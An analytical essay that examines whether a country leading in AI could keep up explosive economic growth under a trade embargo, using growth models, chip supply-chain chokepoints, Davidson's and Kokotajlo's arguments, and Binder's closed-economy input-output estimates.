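# Could one country sustain AI-driven explosive growth under a trade embargo?

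## What an embargo on a fast-growing AI economy would mean

Some researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence to make economies grow many times faster than they do now, and the first country to grow that fast might come to produce most of the world's output. A trade embargo, or a refusal to sell to a country or buy from it, is one of the few ways other states could try to slow such a country without fighting it. Growth today depends on goods from many countries, especially chips, so an embargo would probably hurt the country's economy. It is less clear whether an embargo could stop the growth, because a country that grows fast enough might replace the missing goods before the shortage does lasting damage.

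The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other strengths that is large enough for complete world domination. War is the obvious route, but *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a peaceful one. A country with a lead in AI could grow explosively until it produced, in the extreme, up to 99% of world output, without attacking anybody or breaking an international norm. Other governments would have no aggression to respond to, but they could still restrict their exports to that country. Forethought tentatively holds that the country could accept a temporary loss of output from an embargo and still pull ahead.

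### From output to automated labour

An economy can spend part of its output on more machines, but it cannot buy more people to work them, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. AI that can do most human work would lift that limit. The economy could spend output on chips and robots, use them to produce more output, and spend part of that on more chips and robots.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, write this loop into a standard growth model. Output *Y* comes from labour *L*, human or digital, and capital *K*:

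$$Y = A L^{\alpha} K^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, which they hold constant, and α is the weight of labour, which they set at 0.7. The economy saves a share *s* of its output. A fraction *f* of those savings goes into digital workers, each costing c̄ dollars of computing hardware and electricity, and the rest goes into ordinary capital. If wear and tear is small enough to ignore, the two stocks settle into growing at a common rate:

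$$g = s A \left(\frac{f}{\bar{c}}\right)^{\alpha} (1-f)^{1-\alpha}$$

That expression does not include population. With American figures for labour and capital, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth passes 30% a year once a digital worker costs less than $150,000 times *s* to the power 10/7. They estimate the cost at about $15,000, so a savings rate of one fifth would be enough. That estimate deserves little trust because it rests on a best guess at how much computing the human brain does, and the structure of the result matters more than the figure. If digital workers also do research, *A* rises too, and growth can accelerate.

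An embargo on chips would enter this model through c̄. If it doubled the cost of a digital worker, growth would fall by a factor of 2 to the power 0.7, or about 1.6, so 30% a year would become a little over 18%. That is still faster than any large country grows now. But the model treats output as a single good that the economy can always turn into digital workers at some price. In reality, a country with plenty of steel, software and wheat cannot turn them into chips if it has no machines for printing circuits. Forethought makes the same criticism of its own growth curves, and most of the dispute over embargoes is about how much this simplification matters.

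The physical side of AI-driven growth depends on many different goods. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, AI first directs human workers to make them more productive. Robots then take over the manual work and build factories that make more robots. Microscopic machines come last, if at all. Forethought tentatively estimates that the first doubling of the robot stock would take around a year, compared with six years for the most recent one. Reproduction would probably require a whole set of factories, each making parts for the machines in the others, rather than a single robot copying itself. A missing part in one factory can therefore hold up the rest.

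### How fast is explosive?

The usual threshold for explosive growth is about 30% a year, roughly ten times recent rates. The doubling time, the number of years an economy takes to double its output, follows from the growth rate *g*:

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

At 30% a year, output doubles in about 2.6 years, and at 100% it doubles in one. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when annual world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes recoveries. If the same test is applied to a single country, a leading country that lost half its output under an embargo and then rebounded by 40% would not be growing explosively, because its output would still be well below its earlier peak.

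Many economists don't expect AI to cause explosive growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), the median economist forecast that the American economy would grow 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, a rate that doubles it in 28 years. Under the assumption that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory, the economists' median rose only to 3.5%, a doubling in 20 years, and the AI experts' median was 5.3%. The reason economists gave most often for expecting modest growth was slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity and the car. Some also cited trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The survey covered 69 economists and ran from October 2025 to February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, which has the same title. The survey is weak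 evidence on the extreme case, because Karger and colleagues capped answers at 10% when they pooled them, and some experts had gone well above the cap. It does show that most economists don't expect explosive growth even when they assume these advances in AI and robotics.

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy compares innovation to an assembly line. If machines finish half the tasks instantly, the line still moves at the pace of the other half, and moving people to those tasks only doubles its speed. Tamay Besiroglu replies that such bottlenecks rarely hold output back completely. He estimates that with three quarters of all tasks automated, ten times as many digital workers might match a doubling of every human input, and the number of digital workers can grow quickly. Assuming AI that can do most or all human work, Clancy gave explosive growth a 10% to 20%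 chance and Besiroglu 65%. The rest of this analysis takes that growth as given and examines how an embargo would affect it. Clancy's objection still applies, because a missing import would also hold back production, as a slow task does.

### Embargoes, controls and blockades

An economy is in autarky when it has no imports or exports, whether the country chose this or was forced into it. Autarky is an implicit assumption of the simplest growth models, in which each country grows only on its own output.

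An embargo is a policy that other states impose on a country. A full embargo covers all goods, and a partial one covers only some. The American arms embargo on China is partial. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China among the destinations under it, yet the two countries trade heavily in other goods. An embargo by one state does not produce autarky either, because the target can still buy from others. The states that refuse to trade with the leader form the embargo coalition, and only a coalition that includes every important supplier comes close to forcing autarky.

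An export control requires a licence to sell named goods abroad, or forbids the sale. Since 19 November 2026, a company in Malaysia has generally needed a US licence to buy the most advanced American AI chips. The company can still buy them if the US grants the licence, so the rule is an export control and not an embargo. A government that refuses every application has imposed a partial embargo in practice.

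A blockade uses force. In the First World War, the British navy stopped neutral ships that carried goods to Germany, which Britain could not have done just by refusing to sell. A blockade can therefore close the gaps in an embargo, but it is an act of war.

A chokepoint is an input that only one or a few suppliers make and that buyers cannot soon replace. The standard example is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. It prints the circuit patterns of the most advanced chips using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A chokepoint need not be expensive. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains why with the standard result that a 1% rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by 1% times the input's share of that cost. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, is such a small share of their cost that even a large rise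 in its price barely matters, but without any gallium those chips cannot be made. Cost shares, which economists often use to judge an input's importance, are therefore a poor guide to the damage from losing its supply.

The buffer is the installed equipment or stored material that keeps production going after supply stops, and it determines how soon an embargo does damage. For example, a chip plant that already has its EUV machines does not shut down the day ASML stops shipping them. How long the damage lasts depends on the replacement time, which is the number of years the country needs after the cut-off to produce enough of the missing input itself.

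### What the economy must keep making

The loop from output to labour involves a long chain of industries. Akimitsu compiled the shares below as of July 2026, mostly from market trackers and official statistics.

| Layer | What it does | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Turns the functions of a processor into a circuit layout | Three firms hold 74% of design software; one firm sells about 86% of AI processors |
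| Chipmaking tools | Print, etch and deposit the layers of a chip | ASML makes every EUV machine; five firms hold 70% of all fab equipment |
| Fabs | Make chips on silicon wafers | Taiwan has 92% of leading-edge logic production |
| Memory | Feeds data to the processor from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside it | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron share the whole market |
| Packaging | Joins processor and memory into one working unit | TSMC of Taiwan does about 90% |
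| Data centres | House, cool and connect the processors | Three cloud companies hold 63% of the cloud market |
| Power equipment | Generates electricity and delivers it | No comparable share |
| Robots | Do the physical work, including building the other layers | No comparable share |
| Minerals | Go into chips, magnets, batteries and cables | China makes 99% of primary gallium and processes 90% of rare earths |

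The figure for Taiwan's share of fabs comes from a 2021 report and may well be out of date. A bigger weakness is that Akimitsu's tables omit robots, motors, bearings, turbines and transformers. He set out to describe AI as it exists, which needs no robots, but an economy growing at 30% a year would need enormous numbers of them, along with the other missing goods.

A country's exposure to an embargo at each layer of the supply chain depends on where production takes place and which governments can stop the shipments, so market concentration is an imperfect measure of it. Nvidia, an American company, dominates AI processors, which makes China severely dependent on a foreign supplier but not the United States. However, Nvidia has its processors made abroad, so the United States is still exposed at the manufacturing layer.

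Some of the limits are domestic. A typical new American power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, according to Akimitsu, and in five years an economy growing at 30% a year would become 3.7 times as large. That delay would exist with or without an embargo. The layers also depend on each other. Fabs and data centres need power, wind turbines often need rare-earth magnets, and grid batteries need graphite, so a cut-off in minerals could disrupt computing in several ways.

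### Three cases

Only the United States and China could plausibly lead at present, and the effect of an embargo depends heavily on which of them is growing and who refuses to trade with it.

In the first case, the United States leads in AI and every other country refuses to trade with it. It would lose access to Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chip fabrication and packaging, Korean memory and Chinese minerals. This case is the closest to forced autarky, and it would require America's own allies to join the embargo.

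If China alone embargoed the United States, the US would still get supplies from the allied chip industry. But it would lose Chinese minerals, the many manufactured goods that China makes in bulk, and whatever the allies can no longer make because they too depend on Chinese materials.

If China were in the lead and the United States and its allies embargoed it, China would face the reverse problem. It would keep its refineries and most of its factories but lose access to the best chips and the tools that make them. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, could become the core of such a coalition. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts seven signatories in December 2025, including Japan and South Korea, and 25 by August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the EU, where ASML is based, joined in June.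 However, the declaration is about securing the members' own supplies, and agreeing to give up the Chinese market would be a much larger commitment.

None of these cases is a full embargo today, because each government restricts only some goods. The American rule of November 2026 covers renting computing power as well as shipping chips. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their use changes.

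China has suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, but general licensing and a prohibition on sales for American military use remain (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Beijing says the new chip rule violates understandings between the two presidents and has threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, 2026). A separate pause on China's wider rare earth controls ends on 10 January.

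## The argument that a leading country could absorb a trade cut-off

Forethought's view that a leading country could take a temporary loss and still pull ahead comes from a post by Tom Davidson, who describes it as speculative. Davidson considers a leader that chooses to stop trading so that it can outgrow everyone else. Under an embargo, other states decide whether and when trade stops. Most of his reasoning still applies in that case, but some of it is weaker.

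He argues that once AI can do both mental and physical work, an economy's growth rate would rise as its output rises. If two such economies don't trade with or copy each other, the bigger one grows faster and ends up with nearly all of the output. But countries that trade with each other grow as one bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A leading country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest without trade.

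Davidson then considers the objection that no country is self-sufficient. He accepts that a sudden break would be very damaging, since the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more chips. But he argues that if the break cut every country's output to a third, a leader that had more than half of world output would still have more than half of the smaller total, and could then regrow and increase its lead. He thinks a country might well accept that loss.

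The assumption of accelerating growth has some theoretical support. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth becomes explosive when two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the first loop, progress in some research fields speeds up progress in others. In the second, higher output funds more research. An embargo would weaken the second loop, because a country with a third of its former output has less to spend on research.

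### Getting to half of world output

Davidson's case for a majority share of world output rests on the industrial revolution. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share rose from 1% to 8%. Forethought calculates that a similar gain would take the ratio of US output to everyone else's from 1:3 to 8:3, a share of a little over 70%. China's ratio would go from 1:4 to 2:1, or two thirds of the world. This is thin evidence that any country could pass half, because it is one historical case in which the gain took four centuries and left Britain with only 8% of world output.

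Recent forecasts are inconclusive. The US Council of Economic Advisers argued in January 2026 that AI would probably widen the gaps between countries and that the United States would gain most under current trends, according to CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence*. But the gaps could widen while the leading country's share of world output stayed far below half. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* warns against assuming a lasting American advantage in talent, since about 37% of the world's top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones.

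Even if a leader could reach half of world output, it would take years. With growth of 30% a year at home and 3% elsewhere, the United States would need almost five years to get there from a quarter, and China would need about six from a fifth. If the leader's output doubled every year from the start, the times would fall to about 1.7 and 2.1 years, but such a fast start is unlikely. Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving expects a fully automated economy to double about once a year, but also estimates, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), that overall production would take several years to double at first, because few of the necessary robots and automated factories exist yet. Other states could impose an embargo during those years, while the leader was still below half, and Davidson's argument does not cover that case.

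A leader's ability to absorb a trade cut-off also depends on what it produces. Davidson expects most manufacturing after human-level AI arrives to happen outside the United States, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. American AI systems might, for example, tell workers in Germany how to build robots in German factories. The United States could then earn much of its income by selling AI services abroad, and an embargo would wipe out that income. A leader with 60% of world output under free trade might have much less than 60% of the factories, mines and power plants it would need on its own. The relevant measure is therefore the leader's share of the capacity that could keep producing and growing without trade.

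Davidson adds that a bloc can pass the threshold when a single country cannot, and that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. This would help an American-led bloc outgrow China, but it would not help the United States if its allies joined the embargo. If China led and the American bloc refused to trade with it, the countries imposing the embargo would be the ones producing most of the world's output.

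### What a threefold loss leaves out

The threefold loss is an illustration. Davidson writes that a break "might" have this result, and he does not derive the figure from data or a model. The real loss would depend on which import disappears and how easily producers can manage without it.

He also assumes that both sides lose the same proportion of their output. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two thirds of its production and the other countries lost nothing, its share would immediately drop to 33%. To keep a majority after that loss, it would need to start with more than 75%. But the coalition might suffer the larger loss instead, for example if German factories had come to depend on American AI and the embargo cut them off from it.

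Davidson expects the leader to make up the loss by growing. The number of doublings it needs is

$$\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$$

An economy that doubles every year would take about 19 months to recover, and one growing at 30% a year would take a little over four years. Davidson thinks output might eventually double every week, in which case recovery would take 11 days.

These times assume that growth resumes immediately after the fall. That might be true of a country that had lost two thirds of its factories and could rebuild them with the rest. An embargo leaves the factories standing but deprives them of something they need. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the growth rate is proportional to the level of technology, *A*. If losing the import has the same effect as cutting *A* to a third, the growth rate also falls to a third, and an economy that used to double every year takes three years to double.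 Once the import is available again, the country recovers its former output without having to grow back to it, but it has lost years of fast growth that its rivals may have had.

Even this is optimistic, because in the model, the economy can still build digital workers at some price. If the missing import is a machine that growth requires and the country cannot make, growth stops when the buffer runs out and resumes only when the country has a replacement. Installed equipment is a better buffer for output than for growth. A chip plant can keep making the same number of chips each year with the lithography machines it has, but an economy that doubles every year needs twice as many chips next year.

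### How long a stall the leader can afford

The damage from a stall depends on how fast other countries grow in the meantime. Suppose the leader has a share *s* of world output when the embargo begins and its output then stays flat for *R* years. The rest of the world's output doubles every *T* years. Measured against world output at the start, the leader still produces *s*, while the others have grown from 1 − *s* to (1 − *s*)2^(*R*/*T*). The leader's new share is

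$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,2^{R/T}}$$

The leader loses its majority when

$$R > T\log_2\frac{s}{1-s}$$

With a starting share of 60%, the longest stall it can afford is 0.58 times *T*. With 70%, it is 1.22 times *T*.

| Doubling time of the rest of the world | Share after a five-year stall, starting from 60% | Share after a five-year stall, starting from 70% | Longest affordable stall, starting from 60% | Longest affordable stall, starting from 70% |
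|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 56% | 66% | 11.7 years | 24.4 years |
| 10 years | 51% | 62% | 5.8 years | 12.2 years |
| 5 years | 43% | 54% | 2.9 years | 6.1 years |
| 2 years | 21% | 29% | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 year | 4% | 7% | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |

If the other countries have little advanced AI and grow at about their present rate, the leader's economy can stall for five years with little change in its share of world output. But if their economies double every year too, a leader that stalls with 60% of world output loses its majority in seven months.

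Only the ratio of replacement time *R* to doubling time *T* matters here. Davidson remarks that a few weeks of slower growth would be a small sacrifice, which in effect assumes that replacement times shrink along with doubling times. If building a lithography industry takes years however fast the economy grows, an embargo sets the leader back more in a fast-growing world than in a slow one, provided the coalition shares in the growth. AI might well shorten that time, but by how much is a separate question.

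The same formula gives the leader's head start in years. Forethought's example is a leader whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's, or 60% of the total if there are only two economies. At 3% growth, the leader is about 14 years ahead, and it stays 14 years ahead if both economies then accelerate along the same path. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as its rival and over 99% of the total. A five-year stall would reduce the head start to nine years, which would still give the leader about 96% of total output at that growth rate. A country that gains its 60% share only after its rivals' output is doubling every year has a head start of seven months.

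A stall lowers output but does not necessarily slow later growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models an automated sector that first needs goods from the ordinary economy and then reinvests everything it makes. Changing the supply of those initial goods raises or lowers the whole growth path but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. Davidson can therefore argue that an embargo with a definite end would not ruin the leader's growth. A permanently lower path still matters in a race. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, and a two-year stall would cancel that advantage.

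The delay test makes the simplifying assumption that the leader grows as fast as the others once the stall is over. If it remained cut off, the leader could at best reach its closed-economy growth rate, the fastest an economy can grow without trade by reinvesting all its output. This might be lower than its growth rate before the embargo. But if the leader still had better AI than its rivals, it might outgrow them even if it started below the 50% threshold, because that threshold comes from a model in which both sides use the same technology and differ only in size.

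The coalition might also stall if it depends on the leader's exports. As long as both sides otherwise grow at the same rate, only the difference in length between the two stalls affects the leader's share. With a starting share of 60% and a five-year doubling time, the leader falls to 43% if it stalls for five years alone. If the coalition also stalls for three of those years, the leader falls only to 53%. If the coalition stalls longer than the leader, the embargo increases the leader's share.

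### Leaving slowly, or threatening to leave

Davidson thinks a sudden end to trade is unlikely, because both sides would lose so much. He finds gradual decoupling especially plausible. In that case, the leader would keep importing while it built its own versions of the goods it needs, so its output would never fall, though it would grow more slowly than with full trade.

Slowing down would set a leader back much less than stalling. Suppose the rest of the world doubles its output every five years, and a leader with 60% of world output slows to a doubling every six years for a decade while it builds the industries it lacks. It would still have 54% at the end. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how China is already trying to localise nearly every major segment of the chip supply chain.

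Gradual decoupling, however, depends on suppliers continuing to sell while the leader prepares to do without them. A coalition that understood the plan would have a reason to stop selling before the replacements were ready. The leader therefore could not count on decoupling after an embargo had begun, and would have to start years before its growth alarmed anyone. The work it finished before the cut-off would shorten *R*, but it would have to do the rest without imports.

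Davidson's other possibility is a trade deal. A leader that could survive without trade would have a strong BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), meaning a good option if the talks failed. It could threaten to stop trading and accept only terms that let it go on to outgrow the others. A deal would spare everyone the threefold loss.

The threat is credible only if the leader would pass the delay test and the other states believe it would. Forethought argues that a country with 25% of world output could not demand terms that would raise its share to a majority, because its share would shrink towards zero if the other countries traded among themselves. Even with 60% of world output, a leader that needs five years to replace a missing machine may be in a similar position for those five years. The other states might also refuse the deal. In Davidson's argument, they trade to avoid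 a short-term loss, but the deal would make them economically irrelevant, and some governments would probably accept the loss instead.

Such a deal would also require the leading country's government to control its own companies. An American company that sells advanced technology to a foreign one earns a profit, but the buyer's country learns how to make similar products. The government would have to forbid many of these sales and allow others only at a price that made up for the lost advantage. Davidson says the spread of technology is the part of his argument he is least certain about. An embargo might partly prevent that spread, because a coalition that refused to buy American AI services would also lose a way of learning from them.

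### Could a small country do it?

In comments on the post on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that Davidson was too cautious. He drew on his earlier *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He thought that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a large enough lead in AI, certainly if the lead was years long and perhaps if it was only months. But he said this would hold only if other countries did not attack it or impose a very strong embargo or blockade.

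Kokotajlo and Davidson mostly debated how quickly other countries could copy the leader, which determines *T* in the delay test. Kokotajlo argued that engineers without comparable AI would need months or years to take a new product apart and reproduce it, and by then the product would be obsolete. Davidson had assumed that European companies would use either American AI or Chinese AI that was about six months behind. He granted that after a burst of rapid software progress, a six-month gap might correspond to a millionfold difference in effective computing power, and that copying with the weaker AI might then be too slow. But he expected software progress to run out eventually, which would let the followers catch up if the industrial expansion still had years to go. Kokotajlo expected the industrial expansion to be well under way before software progress ran out.

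To illustrate his claim, Kokotajlo imagined Israel six months ahead in AI with 5% of the world's computing power. He conceded that the United States, with more than ten times as much, would catch up quickly, but he kept the six-month lead for the sake of argument. Israel would convert its factories to make robots, sell software, drugs, films and consulting abroad, and spend the income on rare minerals and other materials. This plan depends on both exports and imports from the start, so an early embargo could stop it. Kokotajlo added that an embargo might fail, depending on how much manufacturing and raw material a country needs to start an advanced robot economy. Neither man estimated these amounts, which determine how exposed a small leader would be.

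Kokotajlo and Davidson came closest to discussing how long replacement would take when they talked about ASML. Kokotajlo thought that a company with the only superintelligent AI could take ASML's data, buy the firm, or outbid it for its suppliers' parts, and build its own machines in less than six months. Davidson expected many months of delay, because ASML's factories contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output and much of its knowledge is on offline computers or in people's heads. He also pointed out that ASML could wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Both were guessing, and both assumed the leader could still place orders abroad. An embargo that included the Netherlands and ASML's other supplier countries would rule out buying the firm or its suppliers' parts, so the leader would probably wait longer than Kokotajlo's six months.

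## How fast an economy could grow with no trade at all

A leading country that stayed cut off from trade could grow no faster than its closed-economy growth rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate after the mathematician who worked out how to calculate it. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses this kind of calculation to estimate that a fully automated economy would double about once a year. His estimate suggests that a large country could grow explosively without trade, but it depends on an assumption about imports that would not hold under an embargo.

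### Why one mix of industries grows fastest

*Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* sets out the problem that von Neumann solved. An economy has a list of production processes, each of which turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others, and it can choose only how much to run each one. The task is to find the largest number ρ for which the economy can produce at least ρ times as much of every good as it uses. If ρ is 1.5, the economy can grow by 50% each period, and if ρ is below 1, it shrinks. The same ρ applies to every good, as *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) explains, so a surplus of one good can't make up for a shortage of another.

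Suppose an economy makes only machines and steel. Every plant needs $1 of machines for each $1 of yearly output, a $1 machine takes 50 cents of steel, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year. An economy with $150 of machines grows fastest when it uses $100 of them to make machines and $50 to make steel, because the steel plants then make exactly what the machine plants need. Of the $100 of new machines, $15 replace worn-out ones and $85 add to the stock, so the economy grows by 57% a year. If it split its machines evenly, with $75 making machines and $75 making steel, half its steel would go unused and it would grow by 40%. If it used $120 to make machines and $30 to make steel, it would have enough steel for only $60 of new machines and would grow by 30%.

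Real economies have hundreds of industries, and governments publish input-output tables that record what each one buys from the others. With data on equipment and buildings added, the same calculation becomes

$$x = Ux + Wx + gKx$$

Here *x* lists the output of every industry. For each dollar of an industry's yearly output, *U* gives the inputs it uses up, *W* the goods it needs to replace worn-out capital, and *K* the stock of capital it needs. All remaining output becomes new capital, with none consumed or exported. By a standard theorem, there is one highest growth rate *g* and one mix of industries that can sustain it. Economies that start with a different mix should move towards this one if they invest for long-run growth.

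### What Binder finds

Binder uses American tables for 2017 that cover 398 industries, and adds two more industries to replace human workers. One makes robots, which cost $30,000 each and do the work of about four full-time employees. The other runs data centres, where a server with eight AI processors costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 is very uncertain because it depends on the human brain's computing power, for which plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

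With plants used as they are now, Binder's economy grows at a rate of 0.56 a year. His rates compound continuously, so this means a rise of 75% over a full year and a doubling time of 1.2 years. He then adds further costs one at a time:

| Costs included | Growth rate, plants used as now | Growth rate, emergency use |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and materials only | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Robots and computing added | 0.56 | 0.79 |
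| Costlier mining and energy added | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Construction delays added | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary consumption added | 0.23 | 0.32 |

Emergency use means running every plant around the clock, as in a war, stopping only for maintenance. With mining costs and delays included, the economy then grows at a rate of 0.59 a year, again doubling in about 1.2 years. This is close to the earlier 0.56 only because the plants run longer hours. On present schedules, the same costs and delays reduce growth to 0.45 a year, a doubling time of 1.5 years.

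Delays matter more in a fast-growing economy because the capital tied up in an unfinished factory could have been producing more capital elsewhere. Binder assumes an average delay of six months for structures and one month for equipment. If structures took two years, growth under emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, even with no equipment delay and no extra mining costs.

Consumption roughly halves the growth rate. If plants are used as they are now, a rate of 0.23 means growth of about 26% a year, slightly below the threshold for explosive growth. If they are used as in an emergency, growth would be 38%. To grow explosively, a country cut off from trade might therefore need to run its machines for longer hours or save an unusually large share of its output. Binder points out that competition would encourage saving. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but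 one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would have more than twice the second's output after two years.

### How long the shift would take

The fastest-growing economy in Binder's model has a very different mix of output from today's American economy. Machinery's share rises from 1.1% to 17.1%, construction's from 4.7% to 19.5%, primary metals' from 0.6% to 6.7%, and electronics' from 1.1% to 6.4%. These shares use current prices, which would change a lot during the shift, so only their rough size is meaningful.

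The United States can't switch to this mix quickly, because it makes too few of the machines that make other machines. Binder estimates how long the switch would take with a simpler table of 71 industries. He tracks the output of utilities, mostly electricity, because every industry needs energy and power plants are slow to expand. He holds household consumption at today's level and assumes no construction delays. If industries keep their present operating hours, utility output doubles by year 4.3, again by year 6.2 and a third time by year 7.7. Under emergency use, the three doublings come by years 2.4, 3.8 and 4.9.

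With plausible delays and saving rates, the economy's first doubling takes roughly four to five years, even under emergency use. The second takes about two more years, because by then the economy has nearly reached the fastest-growing mix. Saving more than about 70% of output would not speed this up, because growth is limited by how fast the machinery and metals industries can expand.

In this part of the model, Binder holds net exports at their present level, so the United States keeps importing the machines and parts it buys abroad now, and only the additional production has to come from home. An embargo at the start would cut off those imports, and the country would have to replace them with the same industries it was trying to expand. According to Manufacturing Dive, a McKinsey report estimates that the United States would have to more than double its chip production and make five times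 as many electronic capital goods just to replace what it imports. Binder's figure of four or five years is therefore probably too low for a leading country that faces an embargo early.

### Home-made on paper

For the long-run growth rate, Binder assumes a closed economy and sets exports to zero. Imports are harder to handle because the tables' figures for each industry's inputs include both foreign and domestic products, according to a note to FRED's *Intermediate Inputs by Industry*. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the tables, explains in *Mathematical Derivation of the Domestic Requirements Tables for Input-Output Analysis* (2017) how to separate the two by subtracting a table of imported inputs from the table of all inputs. BEA has published such an import table for 2017 at the same level of detail as the table Binder uses.

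Binder's appendix describes no such step. He divides everything an industry buys, including imports, by that industry's output. He also assigns each type of installed equipment to the American industry that makes it, even though many of the machines are imported.

Dietzenbacher, Albino and Kühtz explain in *The Fallacy of Using US-Type Input-Output Tables* that calculations with a combined table assume domestic producers make every additional input that would otherwise be imported, together with all the inputs to that input, and so on down the chain. They call this highly implausible for ordinary forecasts, since imports normally rise with output, but they allow for uses in which imports can't grow, for example because of quotas.

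The combined table is a reasonable choice for Binder's purpose, since a closed economy is an even clearer case for using it. But the table is correct only if the country can make every good it used to import, with the same inputs and equipment as its existing producers. Binder's growth rate therefore applies to an economy that already has all the industries it needs, and an embargoed country might lack some of them.

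Subtracting imports from the calculation without replacing them would make the economy appear to grow faster, because it would seem to get those goods for free. Modeling an embargo properly would require finding out which goods the country couldn't make and how much it would cost to start making them.

The Federal Reserve's *A Sourcing Risk Index for U.S. Manufacturing Industries* (2023) finds that just under 30% of the inputs American manufacturers used in 2019 came from abroad. About a third of those imports were indirect, meaning they reached manufacturers through domestic suppliers. The Economic Innovation Group's *Blunt tariffs undermine efforts to reshore high-tech manufacturing* reports that computer and electronics makers import 37% of their inputs and capital equipment.

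Even the official import table could not show which of these goods are chokepoints. BEA has no data on how much of each input each industry imports, so it assumes that all industries import the same share of a given good. If 40% of one kind of valve came from abroad, the table would show every industry that uses it importing 40% of its supply, including an industry that depended entirely on a single foreign supplier.

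BEA has a separate category for imports with no domestic producer. Binder keeps only goods that have a matching American industry, which would leave this category out and in effect treat its contents as free. Dutch EUV machines are probably recorded under chipmaking tools instead. American firms make many such tools, so the model would count them as able to make EUV machines too.

In Binder's international comparison, the calculated growth rate depends little on which industries a country has. He repeats the calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, treating labour as free and using a coarser table of 45 industries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data are faulty or misleading, growth rates range from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France. The United States is at the average, 0.54. New Zealand gets 0.64 and Japan 0.50, although few people would expect New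 Zealand to build robots and chips faster than Japan if both lost all their trade. The comparison does support Binder's view that production methods are similar across industrial economies. It doesn't include China, so any estimate for China as the leading country has to assume that its methods are similar too.

Binder's estimate of how mining costs would rise as an economy grew has a similar gap, because it uses world reserves, and an embargoed country would have only its own deposits and stocks. For common metals this might not matter much, because mining is a small part of the economy. He finds that growth falls from 0.79 to 0.32 if all mining and drilling needs ten times as much capital, and most of that drop comes from oil and gas. A country short of oil could switch to electricity sooner. At 2030 costs, an entirely nuclear grid would allow growth of 0.50, and solar power with batteries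 0.45, ignoring construction delays. But assuming higher mining costs doesn't account for minerals that the country can't produce at all.

### When home-made chips cost more

A simplified model shows how much it matters whether the missing good is expensive or unavailable. An economy produces *A* units of output a year for each unit of capital, and reinvests everything. Chips normally make up a share *f* of the cost of new capital, and making them at home costs *b* times as much as buying them abroad did. A unit of new capital therefore costs (1 − *f*) for everything except the chips, plus *fb* for the chips. If a fraction *d* of existing capital wears out each year, the economy grows at

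$$g = \frac{A}{(1-f)+fb} - d$$

Take *A* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.1. These values are illustrative, but with chips at their normal cost they give growth of 60% a year, close to the 57% implied by Binder's rate for present plant hours with mining costs and delays. The table shows yearly growth for different chip shares and costs:

| Chips' share of new capital | Normal cost | 10 times the cost | 100 times the cost | No chips at any cost |
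|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 54% | 25% | −10% |
| 5% | 60% | 38% | 2% | −10% |
| 10% | 60% | 27% | −4% | −10% |

With a chip share of 5%, a tenfold increase in the cost of chips lengthens the economy's doubling time from 1.5 to 2.1 years. Growth stays explosive until domestic chips cost about 16 times as much as imported ones. At 100 times the cost, the economy would take 40 years to double, which is slower than most economists expect the American economy to grow anyway.

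The cost multiple *b* depends on chips' performance as well as their price. If a country needed ten older chips to do the work of one modern one, *b* would be 10 even if each old chip cost the same as the modern one. *b* could also fall as domestic producers gained experience, in which case growth would recover.

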